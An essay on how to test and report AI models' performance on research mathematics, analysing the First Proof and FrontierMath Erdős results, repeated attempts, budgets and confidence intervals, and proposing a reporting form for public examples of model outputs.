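Testers can deal with unreported failures by choosing the problems, the number of attempts and the budget before any model starts, and then publishing every result. If a model solves two of the ten chosen problems, readers know that it failed on the other eight and can estimate its success rate on problems chosen the same way as 20%.

A fixed list of problems stops testers from dropping the ones a model failed, and a fixed number of attempts stops them from retrying until something works. The number of attempts means little without a limit on the time or money spent on each, because an agent may write a proof, find a mistake and start again many times within one attempt before it gives a final answer.

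Two projects tested models on research mathematics in this way in 2026, with very different designs.

| | First Proof, June batch | FrontierMath Erdős, September |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10, with unpublished solutions | 68 open conjectures |
| Attempts at each | One | One |
| Limit | 24 hours for all ten, no spending limit | $300 and 72 hours for each |
| Who designed the setup | Each system's developers | Epoch AI |
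| Checker | Two or three expert referees | Lean |
| Best score | 6 of 10 | 2 of 68 |

### A fixed list without fixed attempts

First Proof began less formally. In February, *First Proof* (2026) set ten questions from its authors' own research to test whether AI could solve such questions without an expert's help. Each had a proof of at most five pages that had never appeared in public, and the organisers posted the answers online in encrypted form. Anyone could try the questions for a week, but the organisers did not enforce rules or grade the attempts.

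OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems and believed that at least five were probably correct. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts commented on them. For some problems, they made a few attempts and picked the best. The model was also still in training. It solved two problems at first and, in OpenAI's estimation, at least three more as training continued.

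Because OpenAI reported on every problem, readers know that the five came from a list of ten. They don't know how many attempts were made, and several versions of the model took part, so 50% is not the success rate of any one model. The result supports the claim that the model and its human helpers together could solve some of the problems. The count of five also depended on OpenAI's own judgement. The company first thought that its answer to problem 2 was probably right, and later concluded that it was wrong. It called its process "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

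### Thirty-nine graded proofs

For the June batch, the organisers ran every system themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They accepted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times and combine or check its outputs. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new problems without human help.

Thirty mathematicians graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A proof with an error could pass only if the referee was so confident a specialist could fix it that they saw no need to check the correction.

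| System | Passes out of 10 | Cost | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 | 26% to 88% |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 | 19% to 81% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | 19% to 81% |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 | 0.3% to 45% |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. This result is closer to a pass@k in which the *k* attempts come from different systems, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that it is not a 70% score for any one system.

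The referees graded 39 proofs instead of 40 because ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 after repeated errors on OpenAI's servers. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil could well have passed, since its main component, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, passed on that problem and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other one. ChatGPT's answer to problem 6 came from a separate retry. Momus also had technical problems, and its developers found signs of corruption in at least four calls to its model.

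It's therefore unclear whether ProofCouncil's score should be six or seven. Howlett (2026) also gives "six or seven" in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, but attributes the doubt to answers near the pass mark. A rule written beforehand could settle how to treat crashes, for example by allowing a rerun whenever a system produces no answer. This would cause little bias unless systems crash more often on problems they would have failed anyway.

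One extra pass would not have made the ranking much firmer, because ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had different results on only three of the ten problems, too few to show which system is better. Both passed the same four problems and failed the same three. ProofCouncil alone passed two, and ChatGPT alone passed the one where ProofCouncil crashed.

The list was also harder than a random sample of research problems. Before the test, contributors tried their problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the final ten. The organisers discarded two other candidates because a model's answer or search led to a quick solution from published work. ChatGPT therefore scored 50% on problems that similar models had recently failed, and it would probably do better on an unfiltered set.

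### A new batch in October

In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten more problems. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, got nine right, and GPT-6 Astra alone got seven. First Proof describes each score as two higher than in the previous batch, so it counts ProofCouncil's June score as seven.

A rise of two is weak evidence of improvement on its own. A system with a 60% chance of solving each problem in both batches would score at least two higher on the second batch about a quarter of the time. The October problems also had solutions of up to 12 pages instead of eight, and the referees used a new scoring system, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the results into one rate.

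The new scores ran from −1 to 1, so a bad answer could score lower than no answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. Its success rate is 30% if declined problems count as failures and 60% if they are excluded. A mathematician who has to read every proof might prefer Siege to a system that solves four problems and submits six wrong proofs.

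### Sixty-eight open conjectures

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős partly in response to Tao's complaint about unreported failures. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his website. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. A checking program accepts the proof or disproof only if it settles exactly the given statement and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms.

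Each model got one attempt at each conjecture. It could run code and consult 476,000 mathematics papers, but it had no internet access. The attempt ended when the model succeeded, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Astra's score is 2.9%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 10%. The interval for a score of zero is 0% to about 5%, so the two overlap. If Astra and one of the other models had been equally good and had solved two conjectures between them, one of them would have solved both about half the time. The intervals are also calculated as if the conjectures were unrelated, but three are rival answers to one problem, and seven concern the same kind of set of numbers.

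### The solution that cost too much

Astra solved a third conjecture in the benchmark run by disproving problem 1, but the solution didn't count because it cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom measured its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's actual prices turned out to be about twice as high, and attempts that reached the supposed $300 limit had cost $545 to $572. The researchers recalculated every cost and kept only the solutions that had cost $300 or less.

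Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra's disproof shows that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

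The exclusion was fair to the other models, which all had the smaller budget. It doesn't affect the claim that Astra can disprove the conjecture, because the Lean proof is valid however much Astra spent. It also doesn't show that Astra needed more than $300. When Astra had spent $300 at actual prices, its budget display showed only about $160, so it may have spent more freely than it would have with the correct figure.

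### What repeated attempts added

The researchers made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the software. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 | 54% to 100% |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 40% to 100% |
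| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 7% to 93% |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1% to 91% |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1% to 91% |

The intervals assume the same success rate on every attempt at a problem, which is only roughly true because the budgets and software varied. Because of that variation, Epoch AI does not treat the five solutions as a benchmark score.

One success in three attempts is very weak evidence of the success rate, but it shows that a single attempt can miss something the model can do. If the rate were one in three, a single attempt would fail two-thirds of the time. The benchmark run solved neither problem 548 nor problem 571. Its accidental budget of about $550 would have covered the $363 solution to 548, so that failure may have been bad luck. The solution to 571 cost $617, more than Astra could have spent in that run.

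All ten solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and all four solutions to the other three problems cost more. This suggests that Astra's score of two is fairly stable at a $300 budget, and that many of the gains came from allowing longer attempts as well as more of them.

Astra's true success rates on 548 and 571 are probably below one in three, since these problems stand out only because an attempt succeeded. Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, about three each, and all failed. If it had a 1% success rate on each of 60 conjectures and tried each three times, we would expect about two to show one success in three. The table therefore doesn't establish that 548 and 571 were much easier for Astra than the conjectures it never solved.

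The evidence for problems 74 and 126 is much stronger. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also use three. Astra's repeated successes on each problem therefore didn't all come from one lucky idea.

The repeated attempts also support a comparison between models that the benchmark scores alone could not. Excluding the benchmark attempt, Astra solved problem 74 in all five of its attempts, while the other four models each failed in their only attempt. If all five models were equally good at this problem, the chance that all five successes in these nine attempts would be Astra's is 1 in 126. Astra's extra attempts had larger budgets, but none of its five solutions cost more than $300.

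All this cost over $220,000 in computing (about $44,000 per conjecture solved), compared with a nominal $20,000 or so (about $10,000 per conjecture) for the benchmark run. Some of the money went on solving the same conjectures again, which gave no new mathematics but showed how reliable the model was.

### How to read a zero

Epoch AI listed 17 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, including Astra's five. Astra had not solved the other 12 in any of the group's reported attempts. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release, which used an unreleased model.

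AI solved such problems within two months of the zeros in September, so the zeros did not show that it couldn't. The later solutions don't show that GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5 could have found them, because a different model did most of the work with a different setup. The zeros are good evidence for the narrower claim that these models seldom solve conjectures like these in one $300 attempt with this software. A claim that AI can't do something, if based on a benchmark, should therefore specify the model, the conditions and the date.

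A score of zero is even weaker evidence about an individual conjecture. Astra's three failures at a typical unsolved conjecture are compatible with a success rate of up to 71% on that conjecture. The failures on all the other conjectures make such a high rate unlikely, but they can't rule it out for any particular one.

Failure is more informative when the problem is known to have a short solution. A failed attempt at an open conjecture may mean only that the conjecture is extremely hard, or even that nobody can prove or disprove it from the standard axioms. In First Proof's October batch, Humanize, a system built on the open model Kimi K3, got none of the ten problems right. Ten failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 31%, but the problems were within the reach of current mathematics. The referees also found major errors in every proof Humanize submitted, so it didn't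 fail because of careless details.

### Cost and the number of problems

The high cost is a good reason to make only one attempt at each problem. At $300 per attempt, ten attempts at each of the 68 conjectures would cost $204,000 for a single model. Computing can cost much less in First Proof, where ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers cost $117, but the expert referees had to spend two days grading, and grading each new system takes the same effort. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading AI proofs is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

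Adding problems would usually improve precision more than repeating attempts, but good research problems are scarce. First Proof needs mathematicians to hold back finished results, and Bloom's 68 conjectures were already about a tenth of the open problems on his site. For a test like this, a few repeats on the problems a model solves, and on some that it fails, would probably be worth the money because they would show whether a success was typical or lucky.

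Small samples limit what both projects can show about mathematical ability in general. Ten problems are enough to distinguish a system that solves nearly everything from one that solves almost nothing, but not to rank ProofCouncil above ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. First Proof replaces its problems for every batch, which keeps solutions out of the models' training data but makes progress over time harder to measure. FrontierMath Erdős keeps the same list, so newer models get the same conjectures. However, Epoch AI will have to exclude conjectures whose solutions become public, so the list will shrink.

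### The burden of a formal proof

A model may find a correct argument and still score zero on FrontierMath Erdős because it can't write the argument in Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a deep theorem that the ordinary proof could cite. With a $300 limit, a model that had found such a proof could easily run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

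This is a serious objection to treating the scores as measures of mathematical ability, and Adamczewski and Bloom accept that the scores may be substantially too low. It does not cast doubt on the successes, which are more certain than if a referee had approved the proofs. The main remaining risk is a mistake in translating the conjecture into Lean. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements AI had translated for the benchmark, but Epoch AI said in September that errors might remain and that it was seeking more expert review.

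Human referees can accept an ordinary proof and tell a small gap from a hopeless strategy, but they sometimes disagree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the June proofs to build a test for automatic checkers. It dropped one system's proofs and kept only those on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30. Some of the disagreements may have been about whether a passing proof was flawless or needed small changes, which wouldn't have affected the scores.

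### Whether one setup brings out a model's best

Some mathematicians who tried the February problems with AI would object to testing a model with a single prompt. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos report solving two of the ten problems, subject to further checking, and list "One prompt isn't enough" first among their lessons.

In First Proof's October results, GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten problems correctly with one prompt for each. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the harnesses ProofCouncil and MerLean both used Astra as a base model, together with other models. ProofCouncil got nine problems right and MerLean got four. A more elaborate setup can therefore make a model do better or worse, although with ten problems some of the difference could be chance.

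The gap was larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a different setup, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Anyone who saw only the lower score could have badly underestimated the model.

FrontierMath Erdős uses the same software for every model, which makes the scores comparable but may suit some models better than others. In an earlier test on other conjectures, neither the agent software nor the collection of papers improved accuracy over a much simpler setup, so they may not matter much. First Proof lets developers design their own systems, which is closer to Harding and Sharadin's advice to test each model under the conditions that suit it best. Its scores therefore measure the whole system. ProofCouncil's nine correct answers in October cost $1,888, compared with $36 for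 Astra's seven.

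## What a report of a model output should state

Readers can judge ProofCouncil's nine correct answers because First Proof also published ProofCouncil's one failure, its cost and the results of the other systems. Someone who posts "Model X can do Y, see link" gives readers much less information. Existing rules for reporting tests of language models are mainly for benchmarks and medical studies, but a short post can follow many of them.

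### What existing guidance requires

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, for comment. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the draft encourages testers to publish results for individual questions as well as averages, release transcripts, and qualify their claims. But the draft treats the number of attempts at each question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

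The Princeton researchers want to make repeated attempts a basic requirement. They tested 14 models with five runs of each task and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while consistency and related qualities barely improved. Consistency matters to a buyer even when two models have the same average accuracy. If a model always fails the same tasks, a company can give those tasks to people, but it can't do that if the model fails different tasks in every run. The researchers conclude that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable capability. They are right, and five attempts at a question typed into a chatbot cost almost nothing. If each attempt costs hundreds of dollars, it is more realistic to report a single run and make a narrower claim.

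NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) advises testers to state the assumptions behind their error bars. Two models can differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider range of similar questions, so "scored significantly higher" is ambiguous unless the tester states which comparison is meant.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for model reports, also known as system cards, in which AI companies describe the safety tests of new models. The standard covers only benchmarks about chemical and biological weapons, but most of its rules would suit any benchmark. The paper expects the average and the maximum score to be the most informative numbers in most cases, because a single dangerous answer could do harm even if the typical answer is harmless. The average bears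 on a reliability claim and the maximum on an existence claim. Under the standard, developers should also give results for other major test conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that they did not test any. This rule is partly meant to discourage cherry-picking.

STREAM sets standards for reporting tests, not for the tests themselves. One of its sample texts describes an imaginary developer who generates five answers to each question, keeps the best, and retries low-scoring questions up to three more times with different prompts. This would be a poor way to measure typical performance, but a reader who knows about the selection can tell that the score is closer to a pass@k score than to an average.

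The CHART Collaborative's *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) is a checklist for studies that put health questions to chatbots. Its 12 items are divided into 39 parts. A group of 531 people, including clinicians, researchers, editors and patients, rated the proposed items, and a panel of 48 agreed on the final list. The checklist comes with a diagram in which researchers record the place and language of the queries and the number of missing or invalid responses.

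The newest guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside organisations that test AI models. It recommends that testers record every setting they tried, including those they discarded. It also warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

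| | STREAM | CHART | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Number of runs | Number of chat sessions and repeat queries | Several attempts per question, with the number on record |
| Version | Exact version, and whether it matches the released one | Name, version and date of release or last update | Version and provider |
| Prompts | How the testers prompted the model, with examples if possible | Number and source of prompts, including follow-ups | Every change, the reason for it and its effect |
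| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | Discrepancies between repeat queries | Standard errors or intervals |

Under STREAM, a developer can get partial credit for reporting a confidence interval without stating the number of runs. For a public example, the number of runs is more important than the interval, because readers can use it to calculate the interval.

### How often researchers and companies comply

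Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. The missing items included a sample question, full details of how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, and a statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

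No single company's report met the criteria nearly as well as the three reports did together. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. All three companies used a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals for it, but it left out the scores of human experts, which OpenAI and Anthropic included.

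That virology test also shows how much the format of a question can matter. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59%. The test's developer, SecureBio, later had both models pick out all the correct answers, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But a reader who saw only the two scores of 59% could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

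The audit has some weaknesses. All three auditors had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people might grade the reports differently, although they invited the companies to comment on the grades. They also chose unusually detailed reports, so other companies' reports probably met fewer criteria at the time. The companies published all three reports before STREAM came out, so the audit can't show whether they would follow the standard now.

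Early medical studies left out even more. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* reviewed 137 articles, almost all about ChatGPT. Only one fully described the model version, and 36 described none of the model's characteristics. None gave comprehensive details such as the temperature, though many researchers could not have known it because chat apps usually don't show it. The CHART Collaborative adds that fewer than 40% of these studies reported key facts such as the date, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts.

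Some studies from 2026 are more careful to tell readers what their results don't show. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* put 44 questions about vitamin D deficiency in children to five chatbots, once each, and describes the results as a "single-run, time-specific snapshot". *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* limits its conclusions to the responses collected over five days and states that they do not establish a stable ranking. Repeated attempts would have made both studies more informative.

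Anyone who posts a chat with a product that doesn't reveal its exact version can still state the label on the screen, the date, and how they reached the chatbot. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, information quality, and readability of publicly accessible LLM-based chatbots* records all three. Its entry for Microsoft's Copilot gives the model as "not publicly disclosed", the mode as "Think deeper" and the date as 27 June 2026.

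### What carries over to a single example

The rules about versions, dates, prompts, settings, attempts and logs apply to a posted chat as much as to a benchmark. Other rules make sense only for larger tests, so someone who posts an answer to a logic puzzle doesn't need to recruit human experts for comparison, measure how often two graders agree, or state how long a company had to interpret the results before releasing the model.

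The International Network advises adjusting prompts on one set of questions and measuring performance on another. This advice can't apply directly to a single puzzle, but the reason for it still does. Suppose a model solves a puzzle half the time regardless of the prompt. Someone who tries five prompts three times each has a 49% chance of finding at least one that works all three times, and could easily mistake it for a better prompt. To avoid this, they can choose a prompt, start counting again from zero, and report the earlier attempts separately.

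A posted example also needs some details that matter less for a benchmark. A benchmark has a fixed list of questions, but someone who posts a chat chose the question and when to stop. They probably also used a personal account, with memories and custom instructions that a tester using an API would not normally have.

People who post examples often add that the question is hard, but their opinion is weak evidence. NIST used the answers of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions. Its estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. Better evidence would be that several other models failed the same question, reported with the number of attempts each model made.

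### A short form for public examples

The form below is a synthesis of this guidance and the statistics of repeated attempts. No standards body has issued or tested it.

| What to state | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt | A small change in wording can change the success rate. |
| Model and date | Companies update products without changing their names. |
| Settings and tools | A model may fail with reasoning off and succeed with it on, or find the answer on the web. |
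| Stored user data on or off | Memories and custom instructions can affect an answer without appearing in the chat. |
| Number of attempts | One success in one attempt means much more than one in a hundred. |
| All outcomes | Readers can't calculate a success rate without the wrong answers, refusals and crashes. |
| Stopping rule | People who stop at the first success overestimate the success rate on average. |
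| Other prompts tried | The best of many prompts may only have been lucky. |
| Checker | A careless checker can count wrong answers as successes. |
| Human help | Hints and corrections add the user's knowledge to the model's. |
| Cost | A result that took $400 of computing doesn't show what a user can get for $1. |
| Full logs | Other people can look for grading mistakes and hints that a summary leaves out. |

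A quick post can give the most important items in one sentence: the prompt, the model's label, the date, and the number of successes out of all attempts. If there is room for only one, it should be the number of successes and attempts, which a shared link can't show.

### Matching the details to the claim

A claim that a model can produce a result at least once needs an output that other people can check and an account of where it came from. People could fully check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but the account of its origin was incomplete because they could not see the original conversation. The number of attempts matters less for this kind of claim if a lucky guess is practically impossible, but it still helps readers estimate how much effort a similar result might take.

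A claim that a model is reliable should include the number of successes and attempts, and the tester should choose the number of attempts in advance. With ten attempts, at least nine must succeed to show that a model solves a puzzle more than half the time, because the 95% interval for eight successes starts at 44%. A claim about a general ability also requires many questions and an explanation of how the tester chose them.

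Someone who claims that a model can't do something should describe a serious effort to make it succeed. This effort should include several differently worded prompts, preferably written by more than one person, with a high reasoning setting and any tools a normal user would have. The tester should also read the failed attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that these can reveal refusals, formatting errors and misunderstood instructions, none of which shows that the model lacks the skill. It also warns that a provider may be running a model in a degraded state, so it is sensible to try a question the model is known to answer correctly.

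Models being compared should get the same questions, number of attempts and budget. The International Network recommends that the grading always be the same, but allows different prompts if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. In that case, the tester should put equal effort into each model's prompts and say so. Testing the models over the same period, ideally in random order, also makes it less likely that an update to one product or a busy day on its servers will distort the result.

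### "Model X can do Y", rewritten

Suppose someone wants to post that a chatbot can solve a logic puzzle. The usual version would be "Model X can solve logic puzzles, see link". With the form, and ten new chats, it might look like this:

> On 1 December 2026, Model X solved the puzzle below in 6 of 10 new chats. The 95% interval for its success rate on this puzzle is 26% to 88%. The puzzle is new and asks for the finishing order of five runners. The app listed the model as "X 4.2". Reasoning was on medium, and web search, code, memory and custom instructions were off. Each chat contained only the puzzle, with no hints or follow-up messages. The count includes all ten planned attempts. Three answers contradicted a clue, and one chat stopped before giving an answer. The count excludes two earlier chats that failed on a vaguer version of the puzzle. A short program tried all 120 possible orders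 and found exactly one that fits the clues, and only answers matching it counted as correct. The 12 chats took half an hour on a $20-a-month plan. The full puzzle and links to all 12 chats follow.

Six correct answers in ten chats are good evidence that the model can solve the puzzle at least sometimes, because a random guess would be right only once in 120 tries. They don't establish that the model usually solves it, because the interval for its success rate begins at 26%, well below half. A reader who thinks the unfinished chat shouldn't count can recalculate the result as 6 of 9, with an interval of 30% to 93%.

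The post also doesn't claim that Model X can solve logic puzzles in general. To support that claim, the tester would do better to try ten different puzzles once each, chosen at random from a large collection. Six successes would then give the same interval, 26% to 88%, but for the model's average success rate on the whole collection. The tester would learn less about any one puzzle.

### Objections

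The form is for people who use an example as evidence, such as journalists, researchers and companies. Most people who share a funny or impressive answer won't fill it in, and they don't need to if they only want to amuse their friends. Even a casual user can write "first try" or "worked twice in five tries", which makes a shared chat much more informative. If a post has no count, readers can allow for the possibility of many unreported attempts.

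A stronger objection is that repeated attempts cost too much, but the form only requires testers to report how many attempts they made. "One attempt, one success, $250" is an honest report and takes no extra work to write. Repeating every question can be expensive, since ten attempts at a single FrontierMath Erdős conjecture could cost $3,000. It also gives people more to score. The vitamin D study asked each question once and produced 220 responses, and ten attempts per question would have produced 2,200. A tester who needs a success rate can repeat a random selection of the questions instead of all of them. The International Network also recommends a small trial run before the main test, so that a faulty setup doesn't waste the whole budget.

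Some examples will be impossible to repeat because the product has changed. A report should therefore use the past tense and give a date, as in "Model X solved this puzzle on 1 December", because "Model X solves this puzzle" may stop being true after an update. Full logs let readers check whether the answers were right even after the company retires the model. Careful records also make it possible to measure how a model's answers change. For example, *Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models* put the same questions to three chatbots in 2025 and again in 2026.

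People can lie about their counts, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Links to all ten chats make it harder to invent successes, but they don't rule out an eleventh chat that failed. Companies have stronger incentives to mislead than most individuals do. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as a warning, and recommend that an independent organisation confirm any details a developer can't publish. An individual could ask someone else to run the attempts.

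Another safeguard is to publish the prompt and the number of attempts before starting. Earlier secret trials could make the poster more likely to pick a puzzle the model is good at, but they wouldn't bias the ten new attempts, which are independent of them. If the poster reports all ten results, they are still a fair measure of how well the model solves that puzzle.

A specific count is also easier to test than a link to one success. Suppose someone reports ten successes in ten attempts, and another person repeats the test under the same conditions and gets two in ten. If the success rate were the same for both, a difference that large would occur only about once in 1,400 such comparisons. The conditions may have changed, or the first count may be wrong, and either is a good reason to check the logs. If the first person had posted only a link to one success, the second result would not have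 contradicted it.
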